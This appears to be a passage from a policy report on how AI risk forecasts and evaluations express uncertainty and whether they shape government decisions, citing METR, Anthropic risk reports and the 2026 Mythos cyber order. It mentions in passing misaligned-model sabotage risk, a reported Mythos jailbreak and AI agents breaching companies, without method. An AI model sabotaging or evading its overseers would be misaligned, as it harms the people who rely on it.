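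The group has changed its forecasts as new evidence came in. In August 2026, the member who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected such AI in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed progress.

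The new evidence was METR's assessment that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. METR thought Anthropic's pace could be as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times what it had been. AI's contribution would then be about 1.2 or 2.1 times, if its share of the acceleration stayed at 80%. The five-month estimate would change accordingly, and it is more uncertain still because the 80% is METR's guess.

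Lifland and colleagues state the condition "If they're right", and say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. A summary that gives only "2027" would omit the condition and the exception for a deliberate slowdown. That exception matters most to a government, because a government could bring about such a slowdown.

Naam reads recent evidence as showing that events are far behind *AI 2027*, within two weeks of a group of writers finding them ahead of it. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the original scenario are 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's, and OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied.

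Both could be right, because they tested different parts of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues compared the pace of progress at one company, while Naam compared the length of real tasks that models complete reliably. AI might speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks well, long before anyone can trust it with a month-long one. But if the scenario's path to faster research depends on AI completing long tasks, then progress that is ahead on pace but far behind on task length is evidence that the scenario is wrong about how AI speeds up research, even if its dates turn out to be close.

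## How uncertainty is reported and how officials read it

The dispute over *AI 2027* is partly about whether the scenario describes the right path to faster research. More precise time horizons wouldn't settle that question, because the interval around a time horizon shows only how well METR measured it. Anyone who relies on a published range has to know which uncertainties it covers. This is even harder to tell from company risk reports, which often give a word instead of a range.

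### What an interval covers

Suppose a hypothetical risk model predicts an average of 0.3 successful AI-assisted attacks on power companies a year, each costing $1 billion. The expected damage is then $300 million a year.

Part of the uncertainty is chance, which remains even if the model is exactly right. If attacks succeed independently of each other, there is a 74% chance of no successful attacks next year, a 22% chance of one and a 4% chance of two or more.

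The inputs are also uncertain. The 0.3 comes from experts, who might give a 90% interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Expected damage would then run from $100 million to $900 million.

Finally, the model itself may be wrong. For example, the analyst may have assumed that attackers have to break into a power company directly, when AI also helps them get in through its suppliers. Expected damage might then be $3 billion, far outside the interval.

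The interval from $100 million to $900 million reflects only uncertainty about the model's inputs. An official who reads it as a forecast of next year's losses will be wrong, because those losses will be zero, $1 billion, $2 billion or more, all of which are outside the interval.

The 90% interval is also valid only if the model is right. If the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the supplier route exists, the chance that the interval contains the true expected damage falls from 90% to 72%. Expected damage rises to $840 million (80% of $300 million plus 20% of $3 billion), and $600 million of that comes from the case in which the route exists, which the interval leaves out.

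Murray and colleagues explain that the intervals in SaferAI's cyber models reflect doubt about the inputs, not variation in outcomes. For simplicity, they set the chance of success by any route they hadn't modelled to zero. They also expect to underestimate total losses where a few enormous ones dominate, and recommend modelling those separately. If capability tests fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, the risk estimate for every scenario will be too low, and Murray and colleagues expect that doubt about this would outweigh doubt about any other input.

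A confidence interval from a trial shows how much the result could have varied by chance. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the combined estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval doesn't cover the possibility that newer models or more practised users would do better.

Analysts can show some of a model's uncertainty by repeating the calculation in other ways. When METR did this at Anthropic, the results included almost no acceleration, a possibility that the interval from its main analysis had excluded.

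### Anthropic's verbal grades

Anthropic grades its risks in words. For the risk that a misaligned model acts against people's intentions and contributes to a catastrophe, the grade has changed as follows:

| Date | Grade |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

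*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for the later reports, gave the first grade. Axios reported that Anthropic chose the last grade because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The grades show that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much. The step from "very low" to "low" could mean a doubling or a hundredfold increase.

Small changes in wording therefore matter a great deal. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered this risk low but not negligible, leaving out the "very" before "low". Six months later, Anthropic changed its grade from "very low" to "low".

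Anthropic simplified its own grades in the same way in its February risk report. The summary table rated automated research "very low", sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below the table, the company described all four risks as low and concluded that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". It left out the substantial uncertainty about novel weapons when it weighed the risks against the benefits. That uncertainty matters most for the decision, because a risk that is probably low but might be high is worse than one that is certainly low.

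The summary gives no probabilities for its grades, so readers cannot tell how likely Anthropic thinks the harms are. Anthropic was more exact about the harms themselves. It explained what it means by "catastrophic", and gave a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase". The August report also has a section of definitions, including one of misalignment, which the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* welcomes.

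Anthropic later corrected a risk grade because the risk model behind it was wrong. The company discovered that contractors who rate its models' answers had held 133 million chats without the filters on biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have caused real harm, but concluded that there were more likely to be other problems it didn't know about. That conclusion was right, and few companies publish such corrections. But an uncertainty interval around the February estimate would not have warned readers, because the analysts had left the platforms out.

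### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

Governments rely on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for a neutral summary of the evidence, and it also describes likelihood mostly in words. The report calls it "plausible" that progress by 2030 could stall, slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. These four scenarios, developed with the OECD, range from AI that still needs substantial human support to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The report doesn't give a probability for any of them.

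The word "plausible" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. A finance ministry might reasonably ignore a 2% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but it would have to rewrite its plans for a 60% chance. The glossary defines "risk", "risk threshold" and "probabilistic", but not "plausible" or "likely".

The writers do give numbers where a forecasting survey provides them. AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years of past progress would be compressed into two, while superforecasters gave it 8%. An official learns much more from these figures than from the word "plausible". They show that specialists took the possibility seriously, that skilled generalists were less convinced, and that neither group expected it.

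The cautious wording is reasonable because more than 100 experts contributed, with nominees from over 30 countries, and they would probably have struggled to agree on a number for each scenario. The writers also state how strong the evidence is, distinguishing well-documented harms such as AI-generated media from risks known mainly through modelling and laboratory studies. They say they used only evidence published before December 2025, so a reader in December 2026 can see that the survey figures predate METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

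The writers could have asked each contributor for a probability and published the range. That wouldn't have required agreement, and it would have shown governments how deeply the experts disagree.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers, government institutes and independent testers. They checked whether each report gave the context that a reader needs to interpret the results:

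| Information | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18 |
| Assumptions behind it | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access to the model, computing power and time | 7 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 4 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, or their conflicts of interest | 3 |
| What would make the results out of date | 0 |

Even these counts overstate how much the reports disclosed, because a brief mention was enough to count. Of the 18 reports that discussed limitations, ten did so only minimally. Staufer and colleagues scored what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the evaluations, so a low score doesn't mean that a test was bad. The sample is also nearly two years old, and some practices have improved. For example, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report,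 with an appendix on how it carried out the review and what had changed.

Readers need most of the missing items to judge whether the risk model behind a verdict is right. If a report doesn't state its assumptions, readers can't tell when one of them fails. A low score also means less if testers had little time or access, since an AI model that fails in two days of testing might succeed after two months.

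The most serious gap is the lack of expiry conditions for results. Staufer and colleagues suggest that a result might expire after substantial fine-tuning, a change in the system's components or a new use. Without such a condition, people can keep citing a 2024 verdict indefinitely, as they did with early claims that models were too weak to be dangerous.

Governance rules did little to fill these gaps. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only two called for evaluators to disclose their resources and access. Ziosi and colleagues left communication and reporting out of their long list of open problems in AI risk management, to keep the project manageable.

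Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten specialists, two of whom said that policymakers have little time or technical background and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Two interviews are weak evidence, but if these specialists are right, policymakers will often miss a caveat on page 40, so evaluators need to put the most important assumption next to the verdict.

### Do safety frameworks imply too much confidence?

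*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviews five company frameworks as they stood in early 2025. It appeared in a series for authors' own views published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in the paper that the companies write as if they knew things they only believe. They illustrate this by adding the missing qualifiers to quotations. For instance, they add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its second-level safeguards "are appropriate" for its current models.

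Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, without estimating the total risk. The companies thereby assume that any danger missing from the list is small enough to ignore. Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect it, or fails to protect against it. If each failure had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 27%. A company that considers the three failures separately may find each one tolerable and overlook the combined risk.

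They also want companies to state how much risk remains after all safeguards and how much they are willing to accept. They expect people to dispute the numbers, and regard that as the purpose of publishing them. They point out that NASA frequently publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. A good assessment would show a wide range where understanding is poor.

The best argument against publishing a probability is that an unsupported one may be worse than none. NASA can test engines and study past failures, but an AI company would be guessing about events that have never happened. Readers might then treat the guess as a measurement, and Koessler and colleagues have warned that a calculation can make a conveniently low figure look credible. A company can also take precautions without estimating a probability, as Anthropic did when it strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because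 it couldn't rule out the danger.

This reply is a convincing argument against giving a single precise number, but a much weaker one against giving a range. If "very low" means anything, it rules out some probabilities. A company that means "probably below 1%" can write that without claiming to know any more than before. The reply also doesn't help justify a decision to release a model. A company can add safeguards as a precaution when it is uncertain about the risks, but to release a model because the benefits exceed the risks, it needs some idea of how large the risks are.

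Anthropic's risk reports have since addressed part of the criticism, but they describe both the remaining risk and the benefits in words rather than numbers. The same criticism applies to Collman and colleagues, who call the likelihood of extinction-level disasters from this research "very high" without giving a number.

### Experiments on probability words

Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

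*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) asked volunteers what probability was conveyed by each of a set of sentences from the panel's reports. People interpreted the probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they had its list of definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries.

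The finding that a separate list of definitions isn't enough probably applies to AI risk reports too, because it concerns how people read ordinary words. A glossary entry for "very low" would help, but a numerical range beside the grade would help more. However, the participants were members of the public, and officials who read risk reports regularly may understand the grades better.

The IPCC's scale is poorly suited to AI risk because its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, and many of the most important AI risks are in or near that category. In the epidemic survey described earlier, experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% without new AI abilities and 1.5% with them. On the IPCC's scale, the risk would go from "exceptionally unlikely" to "very unlikely", which does little to convey a fivefold increase.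 AI companies would need either several categories below 1% or numerical estimates.

### Experiments on trust and on officials

A company or agency might worry that the public will trust it less if it admits uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on topics such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. The drop came mostly from verbal statements, such as a warning that the true figure could be higher or lower, rather than from numerical ranges.

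This is good evidence for printing the interval around a benchmark score or trial result, which also measures something that already exists. It is weaker evidence for doing the same with risk forecasts. The ranges for migration figures are narrow compared with those for AI, where forecasters can disagree about the same risk by a factor of 200 or more. A range that wide might well reduce trust more. But readers should trust an estimate less when the evidence for it is that weak, and a company that hides the range to prevent this is misleading them.

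Officials may accept a range and still not use it. In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) report experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw study results, and then estimated it again. They gave too little weight to how precise the results were, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also changed their minds more after good news than after bad news.

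An invented example shows how much precision should matter. An official expects AI to raise novices' success rate in a laboratory by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5. A new trial finds a rise of only 2 points. The standard formula weights the trial by the official's variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

| Trial | Standard error | Weight on the trial | New estimate |
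|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 points | 25 / (25 + 4) = 86% | 3.1 points |
| Small | 10 points | 25 / (25 + 100) = 20% | 8.4 points |

The large trial should change the official's mind almost completely, and the small one hardly at all. Someone who looks only at the "2 points" would react to both the same way.

These participants are more like the readers of AI risk reports than the volunteers in the other experiments are, so variance neglect is likely to carry over and would lead officials to overreact to small trials, whichever way the results point. The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI. In development work, good news means that a programme succeeds, but a minister who wants growth may welcome a finding that AI models are harmless, while one who has campaigned for regulation may welcome the opposite.

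A writer has to report an interval and also explain what it means for the decision. When Anthropic put its acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", it would have been useful to add the probability that the true value was above two.

### A verdict, rewritten

A company might publish this invented verdict on a new model:

> Model K poses a very low risk of helping novices create biological weapons.

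The same verdict could include what an official needs in order to use it:

> Releasing Model K with its filters on probably adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Nine outside experts gave us a 90% range of 0.01 to 0.6 points. They assumed that novices will keep failing at hands-on laboratory work, even with good advice. If that is wrong, the risk could be well above this range. The estimate expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if we retrain the model, connect it to laboratory equipment or release its weights. We will withdraw it if our next trial can't rule out that the model doubles novices' success rate.

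The short version is true, but few readers would guess from "very low" that the top of the range is twice the 0.3% baseline in the epidemic survey. The longer version puts the number and the range first because a busy official may stop reading there and a journalist will probably quote only the opening. It also states the assumption that the range depends on, which readers can't infer from the range alone.

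The last sentence puts the burden of proof on the company. If the company promised to withdraw the verdict only when a trial proved that the model doubles success, it could keep the verdict by running trials too small to prove it. Under the wording above, a small trial counts against the company, because its interval will almost certainly include a doubling. The 2025 laboratory trial's interval had an upper limit of 2.62, so the company would have had to withdraw the verdict.

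## What shows that these models change decisions

A well-written verdict is useful only if it changes what someone does, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it did. An official who has already decided to act can pick a risk estimate to support the decision, so a citation in a speech or press release doesn't show that the estimate made any difference.

### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish an estimate or test result that shaped a decision from one that decorated it:

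| Evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: officials changed course soon after they learned of the result | A cause has to come before its effect | Other things happened at the same time, or a plan already existed |
| Citation: officials gave the result as their reason | They at least knew about it | Citing costs nothing, and officials may not state their real reasons |
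| Cost: the decision went against the officials' interests or earlier position | People seldom pay much for decoration | The decision may be cheaper than it looks |
| Comparison: similar officials without the result decided differently | This suggests what would have happened otherwise | Two cases usually differ in other ways too |

Citations are the easiest evidence to find and usually the weakest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a test result shaped a new rule. If officials would cite the result 80% of the time when it shaped the rule and 60% of the time when it didn't, finding a citation raises that chance only to 36%. A rule that goes against the interests of the officials who made it can be much stronger evidence. If they would adopt such a rule 40% of the time under the influence of the result and 5% of the time without it, its adoption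 raises the chance from 30% to 77%.

OpenAI's pause on Astra is fairly good evidence that these models change decisions, judged by timing, citation and cost. However, the Hugging Face break-in happened at about the same time as the test result and may also have influenced the pause. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in state law is poor evidence, because legislators could copy it from an earlier order without considering whether it tracked harm.

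### Experiments with officials

An experiment provides the best comparison because the researchers decide at random who gets the information. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, which combined one type of content (a story about AI, expert information, or only a description of the think tank) with one framing of AI (technological competition or ethics). One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

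Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting how many offices clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the bare description of the think tank, and stories raised it by 34%. They conclude that stories were just as effective as expert information. The messages about ethics also did as well as the ones about competition. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

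These percentages are relative increases. If 5% of the offices in the control group had engaged, expert information would have raised that to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%.

A click takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything, so the experiment measured attention rather than influence on a decision. The expert information was also neutral background about the AI of 2021, with fact sheets, rather than an estimate of catastrophic risk. Still, if a story draws as much attention as expert information does, the attention that a scenario such as *AI 2027* gets in a legislature is weak evidence of the quality of its estimates.

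Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, followed officials through to a decision. They worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities and studied 1,818 mayors at one of its conventions. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Several trials had shown that such letters get more people to pay. The session drew 37.9% of the invited mayors.

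Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether they were sending the letters. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending them. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Because fewer than 40% of invited mayors attended, being invited raised it by only about 4 points.

This is much better evidence of influence than a citation because it includes a comparison group and an actual policy. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. The session may have worked by reminding mayors that tax collection mattered, although it didn't change their use of financial incentives for taxpayers. A trusted organisation's recommendation might have worked just as well without any research behind it.

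In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up the equivalent of about $36 of their experimental budget to see a result. On average they moved their estimates towards it, and further when the study was larger, though probably by less than they should have under statistical theory. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. Unlike the development officials whom Vivalt and Coville studied, they didn't respond more to good news than to bad, but the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out a difference.

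The Brazilian results show that officials can act on research when acting is easy. Reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money, and a mayor can send them without anyone's permission. A capability threshold, by contrast, imposes costs on powerful companies, and nobody sees any disaster it prevents. No trial has measured how well such a threshold works. My guess is that a briefing on AI risk models would change fewer decisions than the session on letters did.

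Experiments on how officials respond to AI evaluations seem to be very rare. *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, but it is about how AI policy becomes partisan. A useful experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could send each legislator one of three versions of the same evaluation (a verdict alone, a range, or a range with its main assumption) and track who asks for a briefing or proposes an amendment.

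### How North Carolina wrote its roadmap

Interviews can uncover reasons that official documents leave out, though they can't provide a control group. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body, five before the council's AI roadmap came out in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 AI governance documents from 19 states.

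The roadmap makes 25 recommendations, none of them binding. To explain why it was broad, short-term and advisory, members said that AI was coming whether people liked it or not, that states were competing and "the first states to organize are the ones who are going to win", that the technology was too uncertain for a ten-year plan, and that the public had to trust the state's use of AI before anything else could happen. Members also often mentioned a shortage of staff and money, and they looked at what other states had tried.

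These reasons don't include risk models or capability tests. That is only weak evidence that such tools don't influence states, because much of the roadmap concerns the state's own use of AI, for example in decisions about welfare benefits, where a threshold for biological weapons has little relevance. The nine insiders also all came from one state, so their accounts don't show what influences other states, and people often make their reasons sound tidier than they were.

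A bill on severe risks would be a better test. North Carolina's Senate Bill 735 would make developers report AI safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It went to committee in March 2025 and was still there when Gaikwad and colleagues last checked in September 2026. An interviewer could ask the legislators handling the bill whether any evaluation had come up, and whether it had mattered more than the state's budget or the companies' objections.

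### From Mythos to the June order

Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified cyber benchmark, is easier to trace to specific evidence. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and confirmed this ability. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a step up over earlier models and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

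On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an urgent meeting with Wall Street leaders. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure banks were taking precautions against Mythos and similar models. Days later, Bessent publicly called Mythos "a step function change in abilities", the Miami Herald reported.

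*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent was also worried in private, and thought the national cyber director was responding too slowly to the danger to banks and infrastructure. His private comments are better evidence of his motives than his speech, because he had less reason to perform for colleagues than for an audience, though he was also competing with the director for control of the policy. Vice President JD Vance, who had championed deregulation, grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

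For a few weeks the administration considered strong measures. On 6 May its top economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said it was studying an order under which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The draft that was ready two weeks later provided only for voluntary review of developers' models.

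President Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks reportedly told him the industry was worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump shortly before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

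Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* finds it largely similar to a leaked draft, except that it cuts the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

### Other explanations for the order

Some of the work had begun before Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments was under way by then. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) says Mythos led the administration to speed up existing efforts.

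Vance and Bessent had also questioned technology executives about AI security a week before Anthropic released Mythos, on a call that included Anthropic's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Mythos could still have been the cause, since officials may well have known about the model before the public did.

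Banks were another influence. In *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, Mueller (2026) reports that Bessent took a larger role after financial institutions warned that advanced AI could threaten the systems they use to send each other money. One such system, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. The warnings help explain why the order gave the Treasury a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws. But bank leaders had raised similar concerns for years, so the warnings alone don't explain why the administration hurried in the spring.

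National security agencies had their own reasons to want early access. Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the administration was studying whether new models could be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block their release, and the final order is close to that. According to the same report, the White House also wanted to avoid political blame for any devastating AI-enabled attack. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to make testing mandatory.

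Industry pressure best explains the cancelled ceremony, but companies also supplied much of the evidence for acting. Defense One (2026) reports that in early May Anthropic briefed federal agencies' technology chiefs, who had received no guidance from the White House cyber office, on Mythos. Anthropic also gave a House committee a live demonstration, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). A company benefits when officials believe its product is uniquely powerful, so the British test is important as a check by someone who wasn't selling the model.

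The break-ins by AI agents can't explain the order, because they became public after Trump had signed it. The testing framework would probably have been ready in August even without them, because the June order had already set that deadline. The timing could easily mislead a later reader, since the White House finished the framework weeks after the agents had breached real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

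### How much Mythos explains

The timing fits Mythos well, and Bessent cited it by name, but the order does not. The purpose section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) refers to "new national security considerations" from advanced AI but mentions no model, test or report. This omission is weak evidence either way, since a president has good reasons not to name one company's product in an order that applies to the whole industry.

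The order somewhat contradicted Trump's earlier position. He had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and a source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". But he gave up very little by signing, because the review is voluntary, the text rules out mandatory licensing, and most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. CSIS concludes that concern about Mythos barely changed the administration's overall approach.

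The review period fell by two thirds between the 21 May and 2 June versions of the order, though nothing suggests that Mythos had become less dangerous in that time. The 30 days therefore reflect a political compromise, and citing them as an estimate of how long a proper test takes would be a mistake.

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, although leading developers had for about a year been judging, as a precaution, that their models might help with biological weapons. Officials may respond more to a demonstrated ability than to a company's failure to rule one out. Biology may also have lacked advocates as powerful as the banks and the intelligence agencies.

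On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable worldwide following a dispute over a reported jailbreak, according to The Next Web (2026). So the administration was willing to use compulsion when it thought the case was urgent. But it was already in conflict with Anthropic, having banned government agencies from using the company's products, and outsiders can't tell how much that conflict contributed to the June action compared with the jailbreak.

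I think Mythos largely determined when the administration acted, but had much less effect on what it did. Bessent and Hassett talked about what AI models could do, not about expected damage or a threshold that a model had crossed. Anthropic had no cyber threshold at the time. The order is therefore a fairly good example of a demonstration influencing policy, but it isn't evidence that a quantitative risk model can do so.

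Decisions like this one may soon be harder to trace. In a letter dated 26 June (*CAISI Letter*, 2026), US Senator Budd asked about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, outsiders often won't know what the government's testers found, so they won't be able to check whether a later decision followed from those findings.

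### A climate scenario that people took for a forecast

Climate researchers have watched a model spread through science and policy for much longer. They developed four scenarios so that different climate models could start from the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating of the planet it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It assumes a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy, and leads to about 5°C of warming by the end of the century. Many studies and news reports later described it as "business as usual", meaning what will happen if nothing changes.

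Hausfather and Peters objected in a 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, arguing that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. The scenario would require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than is recoverable by some estimates. The policies of 2020 were projected to lead to about 3°C of warming instead. Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to keep using RCP8.5 but label it clearly as a worst case and show more likely scenarios next to it.

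Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that its total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total, and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were likely to fall well below the scenario. The disagreement is partly about dates, because a scenario can be a reasonable guide to total emissions up to 2050 and a poor one to the coal industry of 2100. An engineer planning a drain for the next 20 years may therefore find it more useful than one planning a sea wall for the end of the century.

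People make the same mistake with AI thresholds when they cite a precautionary rating of High as a finding that the danger exists. The remedy Hausfather and Peters proposed for RCP8.5 would help here too. A company could state beside its rating that the rating is a precaution, and say what the company considers most likely.

Critics say RCP8.5 assumes too much coal, but forecasts about AI have erred in both directions, so RCP8.5 is not evidence that AI thresholds exaggerate the danger. Experts expected AI to match top virologists years later than it did, and they overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory with its help. A badly placed AI threshold could also go unnoticed for longer than a flawed climate scenario, because climate researchers can compare a scenario with measured emissions every year, while nobody has a comparable record of harm from AI.

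Even for RCP8.5, the large number of citations doesn't show that the scenario changed many decisions. Someone would have to check whether coastal towns that planned for it built higher sea walls than similar towns that used a lower scenario.
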